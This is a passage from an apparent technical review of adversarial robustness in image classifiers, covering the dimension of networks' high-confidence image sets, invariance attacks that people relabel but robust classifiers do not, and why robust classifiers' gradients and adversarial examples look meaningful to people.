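The second measure, two nearest neighbours (2NN), uses the distances from each image to its closest and second-closest neighbours in the sample. In a set with d dimensions, the probability that the second neighbour is more than μ times as far away as the first is μ^(−d). For μ = 1.1, this probability is 83% in two dimensions but only 15% in 20, so nearly equal distances indicate a high dimension. The number of samples required grows exponentially with d, so the method's results for networks are lower bounds.

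| CIFAR-10 images, average over classes | Participation ratio | 2NN |
|---|---|---|
| High-confidence images, normal WideResNet | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| High-confidence images, most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |
| Photographs | about 10 | about 20 |

Salvatore and colleagues repeated the procedure for 18 CIFAR-10 networks, 17 of them robust. Networks with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower values on both measures. But a network can be fairly robust without a low participation ratio. One with 43% robust accuracy had ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs.

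The search also had to move further in the more robust networks. The squared l2 distance from the starting noise to the high-confidence image was close to zero for the networks with the highest participation ratios and about 600 for those with the lowest. For comparison, two random noise images have an average squared distance of 512. When the group searched for "truck" images starting from photographs of other classes, the distances were slightly shorter but varied between networks in almost the same way.

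Most of the resulting images look like noise to people, except for some from a few classes with low participation ratios in the most robust networks. A network with 71% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses (participation ratio 140), dogs (133) and deer (80), and one with 60% produced recognisable dogs (307) and horses (289). The group judged these samples by eye and did not test whether other people would label them the same way.

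The search failed in two cases, for dogs in a robust network from 2023 and for horses in the leading network from 2024. Dogs and horses often have low participation ratios, so their absence may have raised the averages for those two networks.

Even for the most robust networks, the main directions in which the images varied matched those of photographs only slightly better than chance, so a lower participation ratio doesn't mean that the images vary in the same directions as photographs. Images from robust networks were smoother than those from normal networks, with more power at low spatial frequencies, as photographs have. Images from normal networks had equal power at all spatial frequencies, like white noise.

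### The same test on ImageNet and CLIP

On ImageNet, Salvatore and colleagues lowered the confidence threshold to 0.8 and tested nine classes, using only networks with at least 70% clean accuracy. The high-confidence images of a normal ResNet-50 had a participation ratio of over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs of one class. Among 13 networks, those with higher robust accuracy again tended to have lower ratios and longer distances from noise. Images from the most robust networks contained textures and parts of objects but did not look like whole, convincing photographs.

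The group also tested CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text. Ratios exceeded 135,000 both for prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters. High ratios are therefore not limited to classifiers with a fixed list of labels. They also don't require a meaningful prompt, which suggests that the ratio mostly reflects how easily small changes to an image can alter the network's output.

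### What the dimension figures measure

Strictly speaking, each of these superlevel sets has 3,072 dimensions on CIFAR-10, however robust the network is. Confidence is a continuous function of the image, so if it is above 0.9 for one image, it stays above 0.9 for small enough changes in every direction the colour range allows. The figures of 3,060 and 250 describe the spread of the images the search found.

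For the normal network, that spread comes almost entirely from the starting noise. A million untouched noise images would have a participation ratio of about 3,072 / (1 + 3,072/1,000,000), or 3,063. The search barely moves the images, so one would expect the result of 3,060 whatever the shape of the network's high-confidence region. If the ImageNet sample was also a million images, untouched noise would give about 131,000, also close to the reported value.

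The findings on dimension and distance are therefore also not independent. The images keep the even spread of the noise if a short move is enough, but can lose it if the search has to move them a long way. The result for normal networks is about distance rather than dimension, but it is still striking that nearly any noise image has a "cat" image with 0.9 confidence very close by.

Images with a participation ratio of 250 can vary in more than 250 directions. If one eigenvalue is 100 and the other 3,071 are each 1, the ratio is about 769, although the images vary equally in all directions but one. The ratio also stays the same when every eigenvalue is divided by a million, so it can't show how much of image space a class occupies.

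Salvatore and colleagues explain the link between dimension and distance with a simplified model, in which the high-confidence set is a flat ellipsoid of dimension d, placed at random in a space of dimension D. The average squared distance from a random image to this set is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

Here R is the ellipsoid's effective radius. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no thickness, and the second covers any remaining distance within its own d dimensions. With D = 3,072, the average squared distance is about 470 for a large ellipsoid of dimension 250 and about 468 for a ball of radius 1 with all 3,072 dimensions. So the greater distances in robust networks could mean that their high-confidence sets are smaller but no flatter.

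The measured distances are upper bounds, and probably loose ones for robust networks. If a photograph's colour values typically differ from mid-grey by 0.25, its average squared distance from random noise is about 448. If a robust network gives even one such photograph a confidence above 0.9, that photograph is a high-confidence image closer to the noise than the one the search found at a squared distance of 600.

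The comparison with human concepts has a similar weakness. The group estimated the dimension of a concept from photographs, but people would also recognise a cat in a drawing or a slightly noisy picture. The set of all images that people would call "cat" therefore extends in every direction too. People don't see cats in random noise, but the figures of 10 and 3,060 describe different kinds of sets.

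### An earlier study with the opposite result

Higher dimension has also been associated with *better* robustness. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) measured the dimension of class regions. They took a random flat slice of image space through a training image of another class and searched that slice for an image with 50% confidence in the target class. The smallest slice dimension at which the search typically succeeds is d*, and the region's effective dimension is D − d*, where D is the dimension of image space. The method relies on the fact that two flat sets in general position meet if their dimensions add up to at least D, as two planes do in three-dimensional space.

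Across many networks, those whose decision regions had a higher effective dimension were more resistant to random noise and to common corruptions of CIFAR-10 images. The dimension also increased with network width and the number of training images, while training on random labels reduced it.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Fort and colleagues measured resistance to random changes rather than to attacks, and used a different threshold and definition of dimension. But their result shows that better networks don't always have lower-dimensional class regions. Applying both methods to the same robust and normal networks would show whether the type of robustness or the type of measurement explains the opposite trends.

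### Fixed and relative thresholds

A confidence threshold of 0.9 is far stricter for a robust network than for a normal one, because a robust network's confidence in a typical photograph is below 0.9 and a normal network's is above it. The search therefore accepts only images that a robust network classifies as a cat with more confidence than it does a typical cat photograph, while for a normal network it also accepts images classified with less confidence than a typical cat photograph.

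The difference is easier to see in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The confidence threshold of 0.9 corresponds to log-odds of 2.20. A typical photograph has a confidence of 0.95 in a normal network, which is log-odds of about 2.94, and 0.65 in a robust network, which is log-odds of 0.62. The threshold is therefore 75% of the typical log-odds for the normal network and about 350% for the robust one. An equally strict threshold for the robust network would be a confidence of about 0.61.

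The search for blind spots by Balasubramanian and colleagues had the reverse problem. It allowed confidence to fall by a fixed amount from its value at the source photograph, which is lower in robust networks. This tends to make robust networks' sets look large, whereas a fixed threshold tends to make them look small.

A fixed threshold is appropriate if another system acts only when confidence exceeds 0.9, while a relative one is better for testing whether the network treats an image like a typical member of its class. Measuring each set at several thresholds, or rescaling every network's temperature first, would separate the effect of the threshold from that of the geometry. Salvatore and colleagues didn't report such a test for the 18 networks. The normal network's result would probably change little at a higher threshold, since its search hardly has to move, but the robust networks' distances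 could shrink considerably at 0.6.

### Lower dimension as a route to robustness

Salvatore and colleagues propose that the high dimension of these sets causes adversarial examples. The correlation across networks fits this proposal, but it would also appear if robustness came first. Adversarial training pushes other classes' regions away from photographs, and distances from noise closely track distances from photographs, so these regions should be further from noise as well in robust networks. None of the 18 networks was trained directly to reduce the participation ratio. Training a network to reduce it without using adversarial examples, and then attacking that network, would test the proposed cause.

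The group describes machine and human perception as "exponentially misaligned" and argues that adversarial examples will remain until networks' high-confidence sets are as low-dimensional as human concepts. It takes this as a warning that aligning AI systems with human intentions across a vast range of inputs may be even harder.

### Smaller sets and larger blind spots

This study's finding and the claim that adversarial training makes blind spots worse could both be true, because the two studies looked at different parts of image space. This one finds that high-confidence images are harder to reach in robust networks, while the other found higher triangle confidence in a robust ResNet-50. The triangles occupy a negligible part of image space, so a network could have low confidence near almost all noise images and still stay confident across the triangles.

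The thresholds also differ, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the ResNet-50 result held in a comparison at similar absolute confidence. Where the studies measured similar things, both found that the high-confidence images their searches produced for one class were further from photographs of other classes when the network was robust. This fits the larger margins that Paiton and colleagues measured in the directions where the boundary is closest.

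## Images that people relabel and robust classifiers do not

An invariance attack changes an image, within a fixed budget, so that people give it a new label while the classifier keeps the old one. An ordinary adversarial example changes the classifier's label but not the one people give. Adversarial training rewards a classifier for keeping the same label everywhere in the box around a training image. If people would label some images in that box differently, the classifier learns to misclassify them.

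Researchers have shown on MNIST, with budgets of 0.3 and 0.4, that people relabel some perturbed images while robust classifiers keep the old label. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, a small 2024 human study found that attacks produce images that people relabel, but it didn't test whether robust classifiers keep the old label on them.

### Why a large budget forces errors

Suppose two images, x and x′, have different true labels and lie within ε of each other. A classifier that is robust at x gives x's label to every image within ε of x, including x′, so it mislabels x′. Robust accuracy counts this as a success, because it compares the prediction with the label of the image the attack started from.

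No classifier can be robust at both images even when they are as much as 2ε apart, because the picture halfway between them lies in both boxes and can have only one label.

If colour values range from 0 to 1, a grey image with every value at 0.5 differs from any image by at most 0.5 in each value. At a budget of 0.5, the grey image is therefore in the box around every image. A classifier gives the grey image only one label, so it can be robust only on images of that class. The ten classes in the CIFAR-10 test set are the same size, so robust accuracy at this budget can't exceed 10%.

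For smaller budgets, whether a robust classifier makes invariance errors, keeping its label on images that people relabel, depends on how well the norm matches human judgement. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines ε*(x) as the size of the smallest change that makes people relabel x. If the budget is larger than ε*(x), a classifier that is robust at x must make an invariance error. If the budget is smaller, the classifier may still change its label on images outside the budget that look the same to people, such as a slightly shifted copy.

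A single budget can prevent both errors only if every picture with x's label is closer to x than every picture with another label. The l2 distance does not meet this condition. Replacing the goldfinch in one ImageNet photograph with a pineapple changes the image by 19 in l2 norm, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible.

Tramèr and colleagues also prove that finding a distance that passes the test is as hard as solving the classification problem itself. With such a distance, one labeled example per class would be enough to classify every new picture, because each picture would be closest to the example of its own class. A better but imperfect distance, such as LPIPS, can still reduce the conflict.

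### Keeping the logits and replacing the picture

Normally trained networks can also ignore changes that matter to people. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed this with an invertible network, whose output contains as many numbers as the image and determines the image exactly. For ImageNet, 1,000 of these numbers are the logits, and the prediction ignores the rest. The attack takes three steps:

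1. Run images A and B through the network.
2. Combine the logits of A with the remaining numbers of B.
3. Run the network backwards to turn the combination into a picture.

The resulting image looks like B but has exactly the same logits as A, so the network gives it the same confidence as A in each of the 1,000 classes. The network performed about as well as a ResNet-18, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 30.4%. A gradient search for images with nearly matching logits found the same weakness in an ordinary ResNet-152.

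Jacobsen and colleagues blame the cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for finding enough information to predict the training labels but not for using every relevant cue. To test this, they added one pixel to each MNIST training digit, whose position gave away the class. The invertible network made no training errors but misclassified 57% of test digits when the extra pixel was missing. They then trained a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored numbers, and trained the network to make this impossible. The test error fell to 35%.

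Neither these attacks nor the full path of the level set traversal by Balasubramanian and colleagues limits how far an image can change. Tramèr and colleagues point out that an invariance attack without such a limit can be trivial. If a classifier mistakes some ordinary 3 for an 8, an attacker can replace any 8 with that 3. To show that robustness itself causes the error, an attack must produce images inside the box where the classifier is robust.

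### Breaking a certified classifier

Tramèr and colleagues made such pictures for MNIST, the only dataset on which networks at the time could resist large changes. They refined a procedure from *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019). For the l∞ norm, it works as follows:

1. Take a test digit and choose a different target digit, such as a 7 or a 4 for a 1.
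2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize training images of the target digit, within limits that keep them readable.
3. Pick the version closest to the test digit.
4. Move each pixel of the test digit towards that version by at most ε.

The procedure doesn't use a classifier, so the same pictures can test any network. The group made 100 pictures at each budget, and one author edited more digits by hand. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unmodified. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new label.

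| l∞ budget | Successful automatic attacks | Successful attacks by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One target was a 2019 network with a certificate, a mathematical proof that at least 87% of the test digits keep their correct label under any change of up to 0.4. On 100 images generated automatically within that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time. But it agreed with people on only 60% of them according to the paper's introduction, or 63% according to its results section. On 50 digits edited by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

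The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the classifier keeps the original label even when people would relabel the image. The images were designed to change how people label them, so the 12% doesn't estimate accuracy on typical perturbed digits.

This robustness may be possible because MNIST digits are almost purely black and white. With a budget of 0.4, an attacker can raise the background from 0 to 0.4 and fade the ink from 1 to 0.6, so people see old and new strokes of similar brightness. A classifier that rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 still recovers the original digit, because no change below 0.5 affects the rounding. With a budget of 0.3, the old strokes stay at 0.7 or above and the new ones at 0.3 or below. This larger gap may be why editing by hand was so much less effective at that budget.

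### Features that are too robust

Excessive robustness doesn't have to lower accuracy on ordinary test images. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to features that predict the label within a dataset but don't determine it for people. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, even after l∞ changes of 0.4, though it is probably a very weak clue in handwriting generally.

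A simplified version of their model has two features. The first is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the label people give. The second is +1 or −1, and its sign matches the label 95% of the time in the dataset but only slightly more than half the time elsewhere. A classifier that uses only the second feature has a robust accuracy of 95% at a budget of 0.99, because no allowed change can flip that feature's sign. But a change of just over 0.5 flips the first feature's sign, and therefore the label people give, so an attacker can make the classifier disagree with people about every image.

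The problem doesn't show up on the dataset because the two features never occur separately in its images, though augmentation can add images in which they do. When Tramèr and colleagues also rotated and shifted the digits during adversarial training, the networks agreed with people more often on the invariance attacks, but at large perturbation budgets they still did worse than a network with no defence.

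### Training with smaller budgets

The group trained networks of the same design with l∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4 and tested them on the images that people had relabelled. Agreement with people fell as the training budget rose, and even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed less often than undefended ones.

The overlapping boxes can't explain this result, because the test pictures lay outside the boxes these networks had trained on. The unwanted invariance extended further than the robustness. A network trained at 0.2 had only 6% robust accuracy at 0.3, yet it was more vulnerable than an undefended network to invariance attacks of that size.

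Undefended networks also did poorly on this task. A normally trained ResNet-18 agreed with people on 33% of the relabelled pictures at 0.3 and 51% at 0.4, while a network of Mądry and colleagues' design, adversarially trained with a budget of 0.3, agreed on 0% and 16%. The exact differences are uncertain because the two networks have different architectures and people relabelled only 21 of the automatic pictures at 0.3 and 37 at 0.4.

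### Training on both kinds of example

An obvious fix is to add relabelled pictures to the training set. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) generated 500 pictures with Tramèr and colleagues' algorithm and had ten people label them. They trained a small MNIST network on these pictures and on PGD examples with a budget of 0.3, then tested it on 100 invariance examples that Tramèr and colleagues had made by hand.

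| Training | Clean digits | PGD examples | Invariance examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| PGD examples only | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| PGD examples, then invariance examples | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Compared with ordinary adversarial training, training on both kinds of examples at once raised accuracy by 13 percentage points on invariance examples and lowered it by 10 on PGD examples. It still did worse than normal training on invariance examples. The group calculated that training on both is the best choice if invariance attacks make up between 43% and 90% of the attacks on a network.

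Training on one kind after the other worked less well, because the network lost much of its robustness to PGD in the second stage. Human labels were also essential, since retraining the normal network with labels assigned by the algorithm reduced its accuracy on clean digits to 7.9%. Tramèr and colleagues' raters had accepted a new label for only some of the automatically generated pictures, so unchecked labels are often wrong.

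The results are preliminary because both attack scores come from only 100 pictures and fluctuated during training. At one point, the jointly trained network scored 87% on PGD examples and 76% on invariance examples, considerably better than its final scores. Choosing that point after seeing the test results would overstate the benefit, but the higher scores suggest that a more stable training procedure could reduce the trade-off.

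### Larger budgets with softer labels

Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, tried to approximate human labels during training instead of collecting them. They wanted CIFAR-10 classifiers to be robust to perturbations of up to 16/255, twice the usual limit. In one of their examples, an attack of this size makes a frog look partly like a deer, but ordinary adversarial training still teaches the classifier to label it "frog".

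Their method, oracle-aligned adversarial training (OA-AT), gradually increases the budget. Up to 12/255, it keeps the original label as usual. Beyond that, it alternates between two kinds of training step:

- One step uses a strong attack that may change what people see. The network's target is a weighted average of its own predictions for the clean image and for a strongly perturbed version, so the target can move partly towards "deer".
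- The next step uses an attack with a penalty on LPIPS, which keeps the picture similar to the original. Here the target is the network's prediction for the clean image.

The table shows results for ResNet-18 networks. The last two columns give accuracy under GAMA, a strong gradient-based attack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack at 8/255 | Attack at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 8/255 | 81.12% | 49.03% | 15.77% |
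| Adversarial training, 16/255 | 64.93% | 46.66% | 26.73% |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 80.53% | 49.63% | 19.27% |
| TRADES, 16/255 | 75.30% | 35.64% | 10.10% |
| OA-AT, 16/255 | 80.24% | 51.40% | 22.73% |

Simply doubling the perturbation budget lowered the clean accuracy of adversarial training by 16 percentage points and made TRADES less robust even at 16/255. OA-AT avoided most of the loss in clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy at 16/255 was about four points lower than that of adversarial training at the same budget. Some of those four points may not be worth having, since a classifier can gain robust accuracy by keeping the original label on images that people would now label differently.

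OA-AT also improved on AWP, which perturbs the weights during training. In a larger WideResNet, OA-AT raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 56.17% to 58.04%, with almost the same clean accuracy. The two methods took a similar time to train a ResNet-18.

Addepalli and colleagues used the network's own predictions and LPIPS in place of human labels for the perturbed images. LPIPS separated harmless changes from harmful ones only when it used features from an adversarially trained network. They also didn't test OA-AT on invariance attacks. The gains in accuracy show that softer labels ease the conflict in training, but not that the network changes its label when people do.

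The perturbation budget at which an image started to look like something else depended on its contrast. Low-contrast images did so at smaller budgets, while many high-contrast ones still looked the same at 16/255. A single budget for every image may therefore be too large for some and needlessly small for others.

### The standard CIFAR-10 budget

The MNIST budgets are roughly ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. At that CIFAR-10 budget, no training image lies in the box around an image from another class, but the boxes may contain other pictures that people would relabel. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which l∞ changes of 25/255 to CIFAR-10 images reliably misled people.

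Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, looked for such images at 8/255 using their own network, which was at the top of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table. It mislabelled 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three team members labelled the attacked versions of these images and later the clean ones, and GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions. An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave it the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence.

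By this standard, 727 images were invalid, which is 28% of those the raters saw and 7% of the test set. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most raters chose the same wrong class. The others showed no clear object. This result contradicts Addepalli and colleagues' assumption that changes of 8/255 never affect the label people give.

On average, the three people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images correctly. Assuming they would label the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted formulas to hundreds of training runs to predict robust accuracy from the size of the network and the amount and quality of its training data. In one formula, robust accuracy levels off at about 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic images. From these two results, they infer that robust accuracy on this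 benchmark has a ceiling of about 90%.

The exact height of that ceiling is uncertain:

- People's accuracy was about 25 points higher on the clean versions, which still leaves roughly 11% of the clean images mislabelled. Nearly a third of the errors behind the 90% figure may therefore have nothing to do with the attack.
- Another of the group's formulas has a higher minimum loss. Their own conversion from loss to accuracy would put its ceiling at about 87%.
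- The attack targeted one particular network. A different network would produce different pictures, and people might misjudge more or fewer of them.

Still, a network can get a perfect score on this benchmark only if it keeps the original label on pictures that people would relabel. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing the invalid images from the test, which raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

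The study doesn't show that the network already makes invariance errors, because the raters saw only images on which the network hadn't kept the original label. In the deceptive cases, the network's label even matched the one most raters chose. Any invariance errors would be among the 7,371 attacked images that the network labelled "correctly". AutoAttack isn't designed to find them, because it searches for images that change the network's label. An invariance attack on the same network at 8/255, with more raters from outside the team, would test for them directly.

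### Newer evidence from people

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a different method to study the changes that a network ignores. It ran a gradient-free search for images that give nearly the same class outputs in a ResNet-50 as a reference image. People then assigned each image to one of 12 classes. They did better with images from an l2-robust version of the network than with images from a normally trained one, so the robust network's invariances were closer to their own. Some of the robust network's images were still hard for people and other networks to recognise. Images from networks with l∞ adversarial training were more interpretable than those from networks with l2 training.

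This result is compatible with the MNIST results, where adversarial training made networks' labels differ from people's more often, because the two tests changed images in different ways. The MNIST attacks moved each digit towards another class, while this search only required the network's response to stay the same. A robust network can be insensitive to mostly the same changes as people and still misclassify images that were changed to give them a new meaning.

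## How adversarial examples of robust classifiers look to people

When an attack with a large perturbation budget changes a robust classifier's label, the altered image often shows visible features of the new class. The same attack on a normal classifier usually leaves a noisy copy of the original. Researchers first reported this in 2018 and have since seen it with several training methods. Most of the evidence is pictures that the researchers judged themselves, but a 2023 human study found that perturbations made with robust networks can change the category people report. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget, people see the network's new class in only a minority of successful attacks.

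### Larger, more visible or more meaningful

Perturbations that fool robust classifiers could differ from those that fool normal ones by being larger, being easier to see, or making the picture look like the new class.

The first concerns margins and can be measured without human judgement. He and colleagues found that the smallest successful perturbations on CIFAR-10 were several times larger for a robust network than for a standard one.

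Whether people notice a change to an image depends on the change's pattern as well as its size. Random noise can be imperceptible even when it is as large as the change that replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple. Some visible changes also don't make an image look like another class. For example, heavy static on a photograph of a dog doesn't make it look like a cat.

A fair test of whether perturbations look meaningful compares perturbations of equal size. Otherwise, a robust network's perturbations could look more meaningful just because they are large enough to see.

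### The first pictures

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, made a comparison of this kind. Starting from a test image, they ran PGD to find the image with the highest loss within a fixed distance, and they used the same distance for normal and robust networks. Besides MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used Restricted ImageNet, which merges some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad ones such as "dog", "bird" and "crab". These were the l2 budgets:

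| Dataset | Budget in training | Budget for the pictures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 4 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.314 | 4.7 | 15 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1 | 40 | 40 |

Adversarial examples for the robust networks had prominent features of another class and could often pass for members of it. Those for the normal networks looked like noisy versions of the original images. The perturbation budgets were equal, so the size of the perturbation can't explain the difference.

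The group also blended each original image with its altered version. For robust networks, the blends changed gradually and plausibly from one class to the other, without the double-exposure effect of mixing two unrelated photographs.

Most of these pictures aren't adversarial examples in the strict sense, because people may no longer give them the original label. The CIFAR-10 budget of 4.7 is well above 2.75, the distance between the two closest training images of different classes. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that changes within such large budgets can alter an image's true class. If a robust network changes its label to "bird" for a picture that now looks like a bird, the network may be right. The pictures therefore show which changes raise the network's score for another class, but little about its mistakes within the training budget.

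### Perceptually aligned gradients

Tsipras and colleagues also plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, with no processing except scaling and clipping. In robust networks, the gradient followed edges and other relevant parts of the object. In normal networks, it looked like noise.

Researchers call this property perceptually aligned gradients, but they use the term for more than one thing. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, distinguish gradients that highlight the relevant parts of an image from gradients that can be followed repeatedly to create an image of a class. A network could have the first property without the second, because a single gradient describes only a tiny change to one image, while creating an image takes dozens or hundreds of gradients from different points along the way.

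A linear classifier shows one way in which adversarial training could clean up the gradient. Its gradient is the same everywhere and consists of its weights. Let c be the strength of the correlation between a colour value and the label (written as +1 or −1). Giving that colour value a weight of size |w| raises the average score for the correct class by c|w|, but an l∞ attack can take back ε|w|. The net benefit is

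(c − ε) · |w|

With ε = 0.2, a colour value with a correlation of 0.5 has a net benefit of 0.3 per unit of weight. One with a correlation of 0.1 has a net benefit of −0.1, so its best weight is zero.

Tsipras and colleagues compared linear classifiers that distinguished handwritten 5s from 7s. The normally trained classifier gave weight even to pixels that were almost unrelated to the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored pixels whose correlation with the label fell below a threshold. In a deep network, the gradient changes from image to image, so the threshold argument is only a guide to its behavior.

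### Making pictures with a classifier

If the gradients of a robust classifier point towards recognisable objects, the classifier can serve as an image generator. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, tested this with adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks:

1. Fit a multivariate normal distribution to the training images of the target class, and draw a random starting image from it.
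2. Run PGD for 60 steps to lower the loss for the target class.
3. Keep the result within a fixed l2 distance of the starting image, which was 30 for CIFAR-10 and 40 for ImageNet.

An l2 limit of 30 hardly restricts the result on CIFAR-10, where no two images are more than 55.4 apart. For Restricted ImageNet images changed from one animal into another, the limit was 300 out of a possible 388. The networks were trained with much smaller l2 budgets of 0.5 and 3.

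Many of the images were realistic, although the ImageNet classifier used to make them was only 45% accurate. The starting images probably helped, because they already had the typical colours of the class and the usual relations between those colours.

The group measured image quality with the Inception Score, which is high when another trained classifier labels each image confidently and the labels vary across images. BigGAN was a leading image generator at the time.

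| Inception Score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | 11.2 | 331.9 |
| BigGAN | 9.22 | 233.1 |
| Robust classifier | 7.5 | 259.0 |

The robust classifier got a higher Inception Score than BigGAN on ImageNet, but the score probably overstates the quality of its images. Santurkar and colleagues point out that these images are in effect adversarial examples, which often work on other networks too, so the classifier that computes the score may be overconfident about them. The robust classifier did much worse than BigGAN on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better).

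Later systems combined robust gradients with a separate generator, such as a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. A classifier's gradient can steer this process towards a chosen class, and *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports better pictures when that classifier is robust.

How the images look also depends on the starting point and the stopping rule. When Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and stopped at 90% confidence, most of the images looked like noise, even for robust networks.

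### Features of the dataset

The features that appear in these pictures are the ones that predict the label in the training data, and they don't have to be part of the object. Santurkar and colleagues trained an l∞-robust classifier only to distinguish horses from zebras. It appeared to associate horses with blue sky, so using it to turn zebras into horses failed. Classifiers with l2 training produced plausible changes on the same dataset, such as adding or removing stripes.

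Helland and VanHoudnos (2020), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, noticed that CIFAR-10 perturbations towards "horse" often included a rider. Roughly 20% of the horse photographs in the training set have one. A perturbation can therefore make an image more meaningful to people while still reflecting an incidental correlation in the training data.

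### Matching internal features

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, examined the network's internal features instead of its class scores. Let R(x) be the list of values in the last layer before the logits. Starting from a source image x₁, the group searched for a change δ that minimises

‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂

where x₂ is an unrelated target image. The search took up to 10,000 steps with a distance limit of 1,000, which is effectively no limit.

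In a normal ResNet-50, the resulting image had nearly the same features as the target but often still looked like the source, whereas in a robust one it resembled the target. The robust network was trained on Restricted ImageNet with an l2 budget of 3 and classified 92.4% of clean test images correctly, compared with 98.0% for the normal network.

Changing a source image to match a target's features worked even when the target belonged to a class outside the training set, so the robust features aren't limited to the classes the network had learned. When the changed image had to stay close to the source, its features in the robust network could no longer match the target's, but some visible traces of the target still appeared.

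Individual features of the robust network were also easier to interpret. Increasing one feature added stripes to an animal, for example, and increasing another added red limbs. In the normal network, the same procedure produced patterns that people could rarely identify.

All these experiments move images much farther than the training budget. Adversarial training at a distance of 3 affects images hundreds of units away, and the min-max objective alone doesn't explain why.

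### A general property of robust classifiers?

The effect could come from the adversarial examples used in training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested this with randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust in a different way. It averages the network's output over many noisy copies of the image:

smoothed output at x = average over u of f(x + u)

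Here u is random noise with standard deviation σ in each colour value. The group trained a ResNet-50 on noisy ImageNet photographs, without adversarial examples, and smoothed it with σ = 0.5. They then ran targeted PGD, limiting the l2 norm of the change to 40 and estimating each gradient from 20 noisy copies of the image.

The resulting images resembled the target class, like those of an adversarially trained network. The same perturbation budget produced only noise-like changes for a normal network. A network can therefore show this effect without being trained on adversarial examples.

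With less smoothing noise (σ = 0.25), the attack tended to scatter features of the class across the image, while with more (σ = 1) it tended to produce a single object. Even at σ = 0.5, images could lack overall coherence. For example, one picture of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes. More smoothing also makes the classifier more robust but less accurate.

The experiment doesn't show which part of smoothing is responsible. Averaging 20 gradients reduces independent random variation by a factor of about 4.5, which could remove visual noise by itself. But training on noisy photographs could also change what the network learns. Testing a normally trained network with gradient averaging and the noise-trained network without it would separate these causes.

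Any general rule has to require accuracy as well as robustness. A classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust, but its gradients contain no information about other classes.

### Smoothness and the direction of the boundary

Helland and VanHoudnos make that combination explicit. For a small l∞ budget, they approximate the loss in adversarial training as

worst loss in the box ≈ loss at x + ε · ‖gradient of the loss at x‖₁

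The first term places and orients the boundary so that it separates the classes. The second makes the classifier smoother by penalising its sensitivity to small changes. TRADES has a similar split, but it smooths all the class probabilities, not only the one for the correct label. The group hypothesises that recognisable perturbations require both orientation and smoothness.

To test it, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in several ways, with a budget of 8/255 where the method needed one. They then started from random noise and ran targeted PGD for 2,048 steps of 2/255, with no distance limit. They judged the results by eye:

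| Training | Robustness | Resulting images |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Almost none | Mostly similar to the starting noise |
| Defensive distillation | Almost none | Some patterns, but rarely a clear class |
| Gradient penalty | Intermediate | Recognisable parts, such as tyres or antlers |
| Penalty on all class probabilities | Intermediate | Similar parts, more scattered |
| Adversarial training | High | Often recognisable, such as a deer or a truck |
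| TRADES, λ = 6 | Highest | Less recognisable than with adversarial training |
| TRADES, λ = 10,000 | Labels every image "ship" | Meaningless |

Defensive distillation trains a second network on the softened predictions of a first one. It smooths the classifier but doesn't make it robust.

The last row supports the idea that smoothness isn't enough. The results for the two penalties show that a network can produce recognisable features without training on perturbed images. This fits the experiments with CURE and LLR, in which penalties on the shape of the loss gave most of the robustness that adversarial training gives.

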